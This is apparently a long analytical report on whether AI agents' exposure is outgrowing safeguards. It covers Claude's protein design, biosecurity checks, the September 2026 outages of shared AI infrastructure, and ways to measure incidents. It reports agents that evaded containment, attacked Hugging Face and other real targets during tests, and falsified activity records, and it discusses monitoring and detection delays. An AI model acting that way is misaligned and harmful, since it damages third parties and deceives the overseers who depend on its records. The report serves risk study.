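In an Anthropic experiment, Claude designed proteins faster than labs could make and test them. The task was to design binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that this has historically taken engineers months per target. Claude had a 48-hour session and up to 12,500 hours of processor time, equivalent to running about 260 high-end chips for the whole session. It chose where to bind each target and ran existing open-source design programs to produce candidates.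 Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* claims the results matched or beat those of leading human experts. Outside companies then had to make and test the proteins, which still takes weeks. One of them, adaptyvbio, rated Claude at least expert-level at running the design tools but denied that AI can now solve all diseases.

Three kinds of permission would connect the computer work to the physical work.

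| Permission | What it would let an agent do | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering synthetic DNA | Turn a design into physical material | The supplier, or whoever approves the purchase |
| Directing an automated laboratory | Run experiments and plan new ones from the results | The laboratory's operator, or staff who load the machines |
| Using restricted data | Work with information that its holders share only with approved researchers | The holder of the data |

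Ordinary research uses all of these, and each is fairly easy to supervise alone. The combination matters more than any single item, as with an email agent that can both read private messages and send them. An agent that could place orders and direct a laboratory might run many rounds of experiments between human decisions.

An AI model can already choose a laboratory's experiments for weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory, which tested about 36,000 mixtures for producing proteins. The model used each round's results to plan the next, and the cost of making a standard test protein fell by 40%. The work was harmless, and people still prepared and loaded the materials.

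Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude may one day run laboratory equipment, "but we aren't doing that today". The company's laboratory handles no pathogens that can infect people. Bot Mutiny notes that the announcement mentions no outside oversight of the laboratory, such as a biosafety committee, though there may be some. Anthropic also offers scientists a research workbench, Claude Science, which it says asks users before accessing new computing resources and lets them revoke a decision. The same design would suit purchases and physical experiments, where mistakes are harder to reverse.

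### Whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory

Much of the concern about AI and biology is that it could give unskilled people an expert's abilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest published trial to test this in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

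The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that represented skills needed in virology but used harmless stand-ins. They had safety training but no teacher, and the staff who judged their results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
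| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |

On the main measure, AI made no detectable difference. But only nine people finished the core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% in the two groups. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help, though it makes a very large effect unlikely.

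There are signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. These 21 differences are weaker evidence than they would be if the steps were independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

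The beginners often couldn't get accurate technical details from the models, or tell when the details were wrong. Those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video shows the hand movements required.

Beginners gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared novices with and without AI on written and computational problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the gap between 1.4 and 4 is only a rough indication, but it suggests that physical skill still limits what a beginner can do with good advice.

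This may not last. Participants in the eight-week laboratory trial received the last new model, Claude Opus 4.1, only four days before the trial ended in August 2025, and had only older models until then. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate, which made them easier to finish than a complete project. More importantly for exposure, the AI only advised participants, so the trial could not test an agent that directs laboratory robots, which would depend much less on a beginner's manual skill.

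### What developers' system cards report

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's tests at release, reported a trial in which people wrote plans for a biological attack without doing any laboratory work. Those using the model averaged 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic said it had not established that the model needed stricter protections, but released it with them because it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

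Bengio, Clare and colleagues found the same pattern at several developers in 2025. Tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, so the companies added safeguards. This result reflects the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the models. Opus 4 was among the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where people with access to it did not finish the core tasks more often than people without it. High scores for written plans seem to overstate what a beginner could do with them.

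That is reassuring about Opus 4, but less so about its successors. A developer can repeat a written test for each new model in days or weeks, but the laboratory trial took eight weeks to run and another six months to publish, by which time developers had replaced most of the models in it.

### How much the safeguards cover

Hong and colleagues tested the models with their classifiers switched off, so their results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer would receive. But developers can't enforce classifiers on open-weight models, and Epoch AI found in early 2025 that only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI models had any safeguards at all. Many of those models are probably harmless, but general agents can now operate specialist programs, as Claude did when it designed binders, so the general model's safeguards may be the only ones in place.

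Strict classifiers also block legitimate biologists, a problem that restricted access is meant to solve. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic вже керує лабораторією, що проводить біологічні експерименти* that Anthropic launched a programme in September to give vetted life scientists access to its most powerful models. Vetting establishes who the customer is, which a classifier can't do from the text of a request. It doesn't protect against a stolen account or an approved scientist's agent that exceeds its instructions, so vetted users still need limits on what their agents may do.

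DNA suppliers provide a check that works regardless of which AI model a customer used. They compare orders with sequences of concern and verify that the customer has a legitimate purpose. Much of this screening is voluntary. An industry consortium whose members commit to screening has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity, but that figure is old and doesn't show how well each member screens. In the United States, a 2024 government framework applied only to buyers with federal research funding, and the White House ordered a revision in May 2025.

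The screening software has gaps too. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere tested several screening programs with computer-designed sequences meant to be difficult to detect, and the programs missed some. After their makers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the sequences that the researchers judged most likely to work. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so that figure relies on predictions of which ones would work. They left the most sensitive data with an organisation that vets anyone who asks for it. The study is a good example of testing that led to repairs before harm occurred, but suppliers will have to repeat the process as design tools improve.

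Public-health systems are the last safeguard, and they respond only after people have fallen ill. Doctors and laboratories have to notice and identify an unusual illness, and health services then have to trace contacts, treat patients and perhaps distribute a vaccine. These measures work against natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks, so money spent on them is useful even if AI never helps cause an outbreak.

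### Few safe tests and no way back

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an AI agent contributing to biological harm. This is limited evidence of safety because such harm is rare even without AI. If serious deliberate incidents happened once every ten years on average and AI doubled that rate, the chance of a year without one would fall only from about 90% to 82%. We would need many years without an incident to tell the two rates apart.

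Testing can't easily fill the gap. A cyber security institute can build a copy of a company network, let an agent destroy it and repeat the test the next day. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent test in biology, so researchers use written questions, harmless materials and separate fragments of a task. Each substitute leaves doubt about the real risk, and the laboratory trial shows how large that doubt can be. Outsiders also can't easily check these tests, because publishing one in enough detail may reveal something dangerous.

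Delay also does much more harm in an outbreak. In the pharmacy formula, harm grows in proportion to the detection delay, so four weeks is twice as bad as two, but an outbreak can grow exponentially at first. If cases doubled every five days, one case would become about seven after two weeks and about 49 after four. Growth would slow once immunity, treatment or changes in people's behaviour took effect.

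Recovery from an outbreak means limiting further harm, whereas Railway had a copy of PocketOS's database and Binance could buy replacement coins. Health workers can stop an outbreak and treat the people infected, but they can't undo infections that have already occurred or bring back people who have died.

This shifts most of the burden onto containment, particularly where a digital plan needs physical material or equipment. So far, exposure has grown mainly in computer work, where agents already do in a day or two what used to take specialists months. People or outside companies still control most of the steps between that work and a living organism. Removing their approvals would save a laboratory hours or days per experiment. That may be a reasonable trade for routine work with harmless materials, but developers don't yet have tests good enough to justify it for anything that could spread.

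## The AI outages of 3 September 2026 and shared infrastructure

A computer failure can reach thousands of organisations at once if they all use the same supplier. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning, US time. There is no sign that an attack or an AI agent caused them. Some businesses keep a second AI service in case the first one fails, but that morning both could have failed together.

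### What failed and for how long

*ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compared the companies' incident records, and *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) listed the products each outage affected. Times in the table are in UTC, four hours ahead of New York. Codex is OpenAI's programming agent.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Length | Cause given by the company |
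|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | 3 h 37 min | Outage at its Memphis data centre |
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | 2 h 50 min | Infrastructure problems |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | 2 h 12 min | A routing error |

All three had problems from 14:43 to 16:16, or 93 minutes, though the duration depends on what counts as the start. Counting from OpenAI's first public notice, which came at 14:58 according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), gives 78 minutes. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that users were already complaining by about 14:30.

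Anthropic and OpenAI both reported "elevated errors", meaning that more requests than usual failed while others still went through. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notice, which named only Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Grok's outage seems to have been more complete, since it affected the website, the phone apps and the connections that other companies' software uses.

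Google's Gemini may have had a shorter problem. Outside monitoring showed a rise in failed requests between about 14:45 and 15:15, but Google listed no incident for that day, so the confirmed count is three.

Duke University's *AI* (2026), a page from the university's service log, records the outages from a customer's side. Staff had already confirmed the OpenAI outage when they added, at 15:29, that Claude was having trouble too. Anthropic had by then been investigating for two hours. A help desk that redirected ChatGPT users to Claude during those two hours would have sent them to another failing service.

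### Whether the outages had the same cause

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is the only one of the three companies to have given a location for its outage, which it said was in Memphis. It also apologised to "our impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic had agreed earlier in the year to lease computing power from SpaceXAI, but it hadn't said whether its own outage was caused by the one in Memphis. By the following day, none of the companies had linked its outage to another's.

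The timing makes a link between the Claude and Grok outages likely. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* puts the start of Claude's errors at about 13:23, seven minutes before Grok's. Outages at these companies are common. OpenAI (2026) described four between 14 and 25 July, the last caused by a faulty settings update that disrupted logins. If Claude also has four a month, the chance that one begins by coincidence within seven minutes of a given Grok outage is about one in 800.

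That is only a rough guide, because people look for coincidences after the event, and a lease doesn't prove that the affected Claude models were running in Memphis. Still, the lease and the timing together make a shared cause for those two more likely than separate ones.

OpenAI, by contrast, blamed its own routing for ChatGPT's trouble, which began 73 minutes after Grok's. At July's rate, there is about a 1.5% chance that an OpenAI outage would start in any given period as long as the Claude–Grok overlap. That is unusual for one morning but not very surprising over a year or two. The large clouds don't offer another explanation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime that day, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally. Microsoft's *Azure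 status history* (2026), its public record of cloud incidents, has no entry for 3 September.

The evidence points to one probable shared failure and one separate fault that happened to overlap with it. Tauschek is more cautious and describes the day only as overlapping outages.

### How much a second supplier helps

Suppose that two AI services are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for 1% of 1% of the year:

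0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.9 hours

Suppose two AI services are each down for about 88 hours a year, and their faults are independent. A company that can switch between them would have neither for less than an hour a year. If half of each service's downtime came from something they share, such as a data centre, that shared part would take both down for 44 hours. Overlaps between their separate faults would add only about 13 minutes. The company would be without either service for about 50 times as long, even though each is as reliable as before.

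More generally, if each service is down for a fraction *d* of the time and a share *β* of that downtime has a common cause, then

hours with both down ≈ 8,760 × [*βd* + ((1 − *β*)*d*)²]

The first term dominates unless *β* is tiny. With *β* at only 5%, both services are down for about five hours a year, almost six times the independent figure. If all failures are independent, adding a third service cuts the time without any service from 53 minutes a year to about 32 seconds. But if half the downtime is common to all three, the third service barely helps, and the company still has no service for 44 hours a year.

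Customers can look up *d* on a status page, but they can rarely find out *β*, which depends on where each provider runs its models and whose networks it uses. A lease like Anthropic's can change *β* without any change to the product. For a customer who chose Claude and Grok as independent suppliers at the start of 2026, the two may have become less independent by September.

### Layers that organisations share

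Organisations can share a dependency at several levels, and an outage is only one of the things that can go wrong there.

| Shared layer | Loss of service | Faulty update | Compromise by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Every product built on it stops | All copies begin making the same mistake | A trick that works on one copy may work on all |
| Cloud | Rival AI services fail together | A bad setting spreads between regions | An intruder may reach many customers |
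| Software component | Programs that rely on it stop | Users install the same fault | Users install the attacker's code |
| Testing contractor | Several developers lose their outside tests | One wrong setting affects many tests | An intruder may reach unreleased models |

The last two layers were involved in incidents already described. OpenAI's agents used the package store to reach one another, and the contractor Irregular was behind the environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents.

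The right backup depends on which layer fails, as an update to GPT-5.2 in March showed. According to Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, the update switched on settings that the software running the model didn't yet support. Microsoft releases updates in stages to catch such faults, but the early stages included too few machines for this one to show. The model then failed intermittently for 20 hours in seven regions, from Norway to Australia. Customers whose backup was a copy of GPT-5.2 in another affected region had the same fault in both places, while those who could switch to a different GPT model were fine.

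OpenAI (2026) reported an earlier outage on 23 July, when ChatGPT, Codex and its service for developers returned errors after maintenance at an infrastructure provider went wrong. OpenAI didn't name the provider, but the IT news site Petri reports that an Azure outage in California began at the same minute. A bug had marked extra network devices for maintenance, which cut routes into and out of the region. In that case, switching to a different OpenAI model wouldn't have helped much if all of a customer's requests went through California, but a copy elsewhere might have kept working. *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) traces failures at other online services to the same outage, though work that stayed entirely inside the region carried on.

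Two suppliers can also depend on a third that the customer has never dealt with. Tauschek recalls that in June 2025 Google Cloud copied a faulty rule around the world within seconds, and Cloudflare lost several services because one of its storage systems relied on a supplier that failed in the same incident. A company that used both Google Cloud and Cloudflare as a safeguard could have lost services from both.

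Customers notice an outage within minutes, and most of the harm stops once the service returns. When an attacker takes over a shared component, all of its customers take longer to notice, because the attacker wants it to keep working. Mythos 5's malicious package apparently reached only security companies, but a popular package might have reached thousands of ordinary businesses in the same time.

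### When users move to the surviving service

When a service fails, its users switch to others, and the extra load can bring down a service that was working normally. For example, three AI services might each carry 100 units of work and have capacity for 150. If one fails and its users divide evenly between the other two, each reaches its capacity. If two fail, the third receives 300 units, twice what it can handle. Software also repeats failed requests automatically, which sends even more traffic to an overloaded service.

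Tauschek thinks redirected users and repeated requests may have put extra pressure on the other providers that morning. The order of events fits this explanation for ChatGPT, which failed last. However, a routing error can cause an overload without any new users. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 14 July a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's existing traffic to a small part of its capacity, and people couldn't load the site or sign in for about 40 minutes. Only OpenAI's traffic figures could show whether redirected users contributed to ChatGPT's outage on 3 September.

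The evidence for such overloads is much stronger within a single company. On 19 July, maintenance took one regional copy of an OpenAI database out of use. The remaining capacity couldn't carry the full load, and the automatic system didn't move enough traffic to other regions, according to OpenAI (2026). Engineers had to redirect it by hand. On 29 May, Azure's OpenAI service went down, then failed again two hours later while it was recovering. Microsoft traced the second failure to one of its internal services, which was repeating requests without a sufficient limit.

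Agents could add more to this load than people do because they may keep retrying. Someone who can't reach a chatbot will probably give up after a few attempts and do something else. An agent with strong task persistence, or the software around it, may retry for hours and then take the whole task to a rival service.

### Britain's financial regulators

Banks depend heavily on shared technology. The Bank of England has published two assessments of what AI might change, which reach different conclusions because they address different risks.

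On 1 April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the evidence suggested financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI, including agents, "in a manner that would present systemic risk", meaning a risk to the financial system as a whole (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She expected the risk to increase, perhaps rapidly, because firms intended to use more advanced AI. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

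That finding counts against the claim that exposure is outgrowing safeguards, at least for British finance in early 2026. It comes from a regulator that can question the firms directly. But it came six days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it concerned the AI that banks use themselves.

By 9 July, the Bank's governor was more worried about other people's use of AI. In a letter to the same committee, Bailey (2026) warned that faster discovery and exploitation of software flaws could have consequences across the financial system, partly because so many firms share suppliers and software components. But he noted that success in simulated networks doesn't show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended bank, and that the most powerful models were restricted and expensive to run at scale. He added that these limits may not last.

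Its more unusual argument is that AI could cause disruption without any attacker. If AI finds many more flaws, banks and their suppliers must install many more fixes, and each change can break something. For example, if one change in 500 causes an outage, a supplier that goes from 1,000 changes a year to 3,000 would go from two outages a year to six, unless it tests each change better. If 40 banks use that supplier, each outage would affect all of them.

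Something similar happened at Microsoft on 30 September, although it had no reported connection with AI. Microsoft had paused some operating system updates for network equipment. When the pause ended, many updates resumed within a short time and overwhelmed the system that distributes settings. Customers in 33 regions had trouble managing their networks, and some lost their connection to Azure.

The most often quoted measure of concentration is the top three cloud providers' 73% share. It appears to come from a survey of AI in UK financial services that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in 2024. The figure seems to count how often firms named each provider, so a bank trying out a note-taking tool in a cloud would count as much as one running its fraud checks there. That would make 73% a poor measure of how much critical work depends on the three companies. Breeden said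 the regulators would run the next survey in 2026.

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority also set up an AI Consortium with industry in May 2025. Its members are studying dependence on a few model providers and whether AI could spread trouble faster through financial markets. They were due to report in 2026. The Bank is separately using simulations to study whether AI trading agents might all buy or sell at once. That would be a common-cause failure even though every service was working normally. If many funds use the same model and it interprets news the same way for all of them, they could sell together and deepen a fall in prices.

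Under Britain's critical third parties regime, HM Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure might threaten the stability of the financial system, and regulators can then oversee the services it provides to financial firms. The regulators published the rules in November 2024, but Breeden's letter reported no designations. The Treasury Committee had asked why designation was taking so long and wanted the major AI and cloud companies designated by the end of 2026. On 9 July, Bailey wrote that the first designations were still expected "in the next few days", and named no companies. Neither letter provides evidence that the regime has made any supplier safer.

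Even then, designation would leave gaps. Bailey points out that suppliers too small for the regime may still serve several sectors, and that banks also depend on power and telephone companies, which financial regulators don't supervise.

### Many banks recovering at once

A shared failure also puts pressure on whatever people use to recover from it. Suppose 20 banks together handle 30 million payments a day, spread evenly over the day, and use the same AI model to review the 1% that look suspicious. A three-hour outage would leave 37,500 payments unreviewed. If a person needs ten minutes for each, reviewing the backlog would take 6,250 hours of work.

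Each bank's share is about 312 hours, so each bank would need just over 100 trained people for three hours. One bank might manage this by hiring temporary reviewers or borrowing staff from a partner, but 20 banks would all be looking for the same people. Until it found enough reviewers, each bank would have to hold the suspicious payments or let them through unchecked. Holding them is the cautious choice, but it means honest customers don't get paid.

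Bailey proposes to give such cases more weight in the Bank's stress tests, which would include disruption at many firms at once. The Bank is also considering whether the most important services need stronger ways to recover. One is a "bare metal rebuild", in which staff reinstall a system from scratch in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service while the main one is down, for instance by processing wages and card payments and leaving everything else until later. These were only options in July. A stand-in would do little for the 20 banks if it used the same AI model.

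### The case for concentration

Splitting the work among many small suppliers would reduce these shared failures, but it could easily make the average customer worse off. If a large provider is down 0.5% of the time and small ones are down 2%, a customer loses 44 hours of service a year with the large provider and 175 with a small one. A single business would sensibly choose the large provider. The harm from that choice falls mainly on society, because an outage stops many businesses in the same hour and leaves fewer substitutes.

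A large provider can also repair a fault for all its customers. In March, Microsoft's engineers withdrew the faulty GPT-5.2 settings, and customers didn't have to install anything. The repair took almost 15 hours, during which too many requests went to a few regions because data about spare capacity was incomplete. That is still much shorter than the wait at the water company, which won't update its pumps until April.

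The same central control helps against misuse and overreach. A provider that learns of a new way to hijack agents can update its classifiers once and protect every customer. OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own systems. Nobody could shut down 1,200 copies of an open-weight model this way if they were running on computers in different countries.

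### When a precaution causes the outage

Automatic protections have turned several small faults into large ones. During the 23 July outage, OpenAI's services began to recover at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time. Then the provider's defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, activated in more regions and began discarding traffic. The services did not fully recover until about 2:26 p.m.

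On 29 May, lightning cut the mains power to several Microsoft data centres near the American west coast. The backup generators worked, but parts of the cooling equipment had faulted and locked themselves to prevent damage. The buildings heated up, and computers switched themselves off to protect their hardware and data. This happened in all three of the region's zones, which Microsoft generally keeps isolated so that they won't fail together. Engineers had the temperature under control in less than two hours. Checking the stored data by hand took much longer, and the last services were back about 22 hours after the trouble began.

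An automatic health check disrupted Azure's AI services in Sweden on 29 September. A surge in traffic had left the services short of network connections, and the check restarted any machine that couldn't reach its database. Healthy machines kept restarting, which left more work for the others. For hours, Microsoft tried to fix the problem by adding capacity, but service began to recover only when engineers changed the check so that it no longer needed the database.

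These protections all had a sound purpose, and Microsoft's cooling system may well have saved expensive equipment. But each one responded to a local danger without measuring how much a shutdown would harm customers. Microsoft is now reviewing whether its cooling could run at reduced strength during such a fault instead of locking completely.

AI developers face a harder version of this choice. If a developer discovered that a widely used model had begun sending customers' credentials to strangers, switching it off would stop the leak everywhere, but would also cut off every pharmacy, bank and help desk that relies on it. The US directive that forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 worldwide showed that such a shutdown can happen for reasons other than a technical fault. Customers can usually wait out a three-hour outage, but a safety shutdown lasts until somebody fixes the model or shows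 that it is safe.

When more people depend on a model, a shutdown over a false alarm does more damage, so its developer may hesitate longer to stop it. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June, even though no customers would have lost anything from a pause. The pressure to wait for more proof would be much greater if the model had millions of paying users. Critical deployment can therefore weaken containment as well as increase the harm from each mistake.

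A narrower switch would make the decision easier. The developer could stop the model from sending messages or making payments while still letting it read and answer questions. It could also move customers back to an older model, provided that model didn't have the same fault and the developer had kept enough computers ready to run it.

### Keeping a backup that works

Ticong suggests testing a backup model by temporarily removing the main one from a task and seeing whether staff can finish with the backup. They may find that nobody has an account for it, or that its answers are in a format the company's software can't read. Tauschek recommends similar drills for clouds and network routes, and advises companies to decide beforehand which jobs can wait, which can use a smaller model and which must be done by hand.

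Large companies skip rehearsals too. In 2017, an Amazon employee who meant to remove some servers mistyped a number and removed far too many. Recovery took more than four hours because Amazon hadn't fully restarted those systems in years. Amazon also couldn't use its status page properly, because the page relied on the failed system.

Agents make switching models harder because they may have finished only part of a job. If an agent paying 40 invoices loses its model after sending the 25th payment but before recording it, the replacement will find only 24 payments recorded and send the 25th again. To prevent this, the company can give each invoice a unique number and have the payment system reject any number it has already processed. It should also store the list of completed steps outside the AI provider's systems, so that the replacement can read it during an outage. Even after fixing its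 outage on 3 September, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex from their phones might have to pair the devices again.

A backup agent that can take over immediately in an outage needs working credentials and the same permissions as the agent it replaces. This gives attackers a second set of credentials to steal, which the company rarely uses and may not watch closely. The company could avoid much of this risk by giving the backup read-only access, so that it answers customers and queues their payments for a person to approve. Some payments would be late, but a delay of a few hours is usually a smaller problem than an unwatched backup with access to the bank account.

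## How to tell whether exposure is growing faster than safeguards

The cases so far come from organisations that noticed a problem and disclosed it publicly. They show that particular safeguards failed, but they can't establish a trend. Establishing one requires measuring exposure and safeguards repeatedly and comparing the results.

### Why incident counts prove little

Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 AI incidents in 2024, up from 149 in 2023, based on reports in the public AI Incident Database. But people used AI more in 2024, and journalists wrote about it more, so the count could have risen even if the systems had become safer.

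Suppose agents work for 10 million hours in one year and 40 million in the next, while reported incidents double from 100 to 200. The reported rate has halved, from 10 per million hours to 5. If reporting also improved, from one incident in five to two in five, then there were 500 incidents each year and the true rate fell by three-quarters.

Nobody can do this calculation for real agents because no company publishes its total agent-hours. A falling rate also wouldn't refute the claim, which is about total harm. In the example, reported incidents still double, and each may do more damage if agents have gained wider permissions.

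The total also depends on what counts as one incident. On 9 September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major incidents in which agents had evaded containment. By the end of that month, five organisations (OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI, Meta and Google) had disclosed at least eight separate cases in which agents under test had attacked real targets. Incidents may also be found long after they happen. Anthropic's January break-in became known only in August, through the company's own search.

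*Progress Report March–June 2026* describes METR's collection of agent incidents. To separate serious cases from trivial ones, METR rates how far each agent knowingly exceeded its authority and what it did to hide this. The collection mixes public reports, private reports from companies and cheating in METR's own tests, so it is a better guide to what agents do than to how often they do it. METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Incident reports supply some of those facts, but calculating a rate would also require the total hours of agent use, which they don't include.

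### Five comparisons

It is more useful to compare each kind of exposure with the safeguard that should limit it.

| Exposure and safeguard | Public source and latest reading | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that can act, against approval gates | Stein: 65% of tool downloads in February 2026. Anthropic: a human seemed to be involved in 73% of sampled tool calls | More tools can act, and reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Narrow tools replace broad ones, and reviewers catch most planted errors |
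| Unattended running time, against detection delay | Anthropic: one turn in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026. Incident reports: delays from minutes to seven months | Runs get longer while delays stay at days or months | Delays shrink faster than runs lengthen, in surprise drills as well as known incidents |
| Harm found in use, against harm predicted by tests | Incident reports and system cards: audits gave no warning of how severe Mythos 5's behaviour would be | Harm in use keeps exceeding the predictions | Harm in use matches the predictions or falls below them |
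| Spread of a capability, against repair time | Epoch AI: open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber security in October 2026. Verizon: 43 days to resolve a critical flaw | Open-weight models catch up before most organisations finish repairs | Nearly all critical flaws are gone before open-weight models catch up |
| Shared dependence, against rehearsed fallback | Status pages: three AI services down together for 93 minutes in September 2026. No public count of rehearsals | Shared outages grow longer, and customers can't switch | Drills show that customers can switch to a truly separate supplier |

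Stein and Anthropic studied different agents, so their figures can't show whether approval is keeping pace for any one group. The 65% also includes harmless tools, such as ones that save text files. A person who approves everything without reading it still counts as involved. Companies don't appear to publish what share of planted errors their reviewers catch.

Known detection delays leave out incidents that nobody has detected, so better searching can make the record look worse. When Anthropic searched its old transcripts again in August, the longest known delay in its tests rose from about three months to seven because the search turned up an old incident. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) warns that known delays could also fall simply because agents get better at altering their records and the worst cases never come to light. Investigators could reconstruct recent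 attacks because the agents left so much evidence in their reasoning and logs, but some of OpenAI's agents had already falsified parts of their activity records. Rein wants companies to treat the systems that record agents' actions as critical to security.

Comparing predicted harm with harm in use requires tests that can predict harm, but existing tests rank models differently. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 safety benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.10. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. Some disagreement is expected because the tests covered different risks, such as carrying out harmful requests and obeying hidden instructions, and a model can be good at resisting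 one and bad at resisting the other. Even so, no single safety score is enough to predict harm in use.

Li and colleagues also found that most of the benchmarks put agents in constrained sandboxes. Real runs can last much longer, and when software summarises the older part of an agent's record, the summary may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite research in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the text passed 100,000 tokens (very roughly 75,000 words), so a test that ends before that point would miss the shift.

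Verizon's 43-day repair time is much shorter than the six months open-weight models take to catch up, but it excludes flaws that organisations never repair. At a plant that installs fixes once a year, open-weight models already catch up before the fixes are installed.

Fallback is the hardest safeguard to observe. Companies rarely publish their drills and have the least reason to publish the ones that went badly. A customer that doesn't complain during an outage may have switched to a good backup, or may not have needed the service then.

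### How many actions fit into a delay

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) provides the numbers for a rough calculation of what a detection delay allows. The company recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions and described the agents as active inside its systems for two and a half days, which would give

17,600 ÷ 60 hours ≈ 290 actions an hour

This rate is too high, because the two figures cover different periods. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports Hugging Face's later clarification that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, with two and a half of them inside its own systems. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the exact times for the recovered actions, which ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. That is nearly 108 hours, or about 163 actions an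 hour.

| Delay | Actions at 290 an hour | Actions at 163 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 290 | 163 |
| Eight days | about 56,000 | about 31,000 |

Even at the lower rate, a person who needed 30 seconds to check each action would take 82 minutes to review one hour of activity, so one person couldn't keep up during the attack. Roughly eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that made OpenAI stop its tests. Reviewing eight days of activity would take one person about 260 hours, or more than six working weeks.

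OpenAI responded much faster in another case Rein cites, in which an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. At 163 actions an hour, an agent could take about 50 actions before the review began and about 400 more before the run ended. Detection was quick, so most of the delay came from deciding what to do and doing it, as at Binance.

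The constant rate is only an illustration. The real attack sped up as agents joined and slowed when many of them suddenly stopped on 12 July. Hugging Face shut the rest out the next day, so the 31,000 actions never took place there. The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 failed, whereas PocketOS lost its database to a single request. An hour's delay may be short enough to stop an attack that needs thousands of attempts, but not one that needs a single request.

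### METR's assessment of four AI companies

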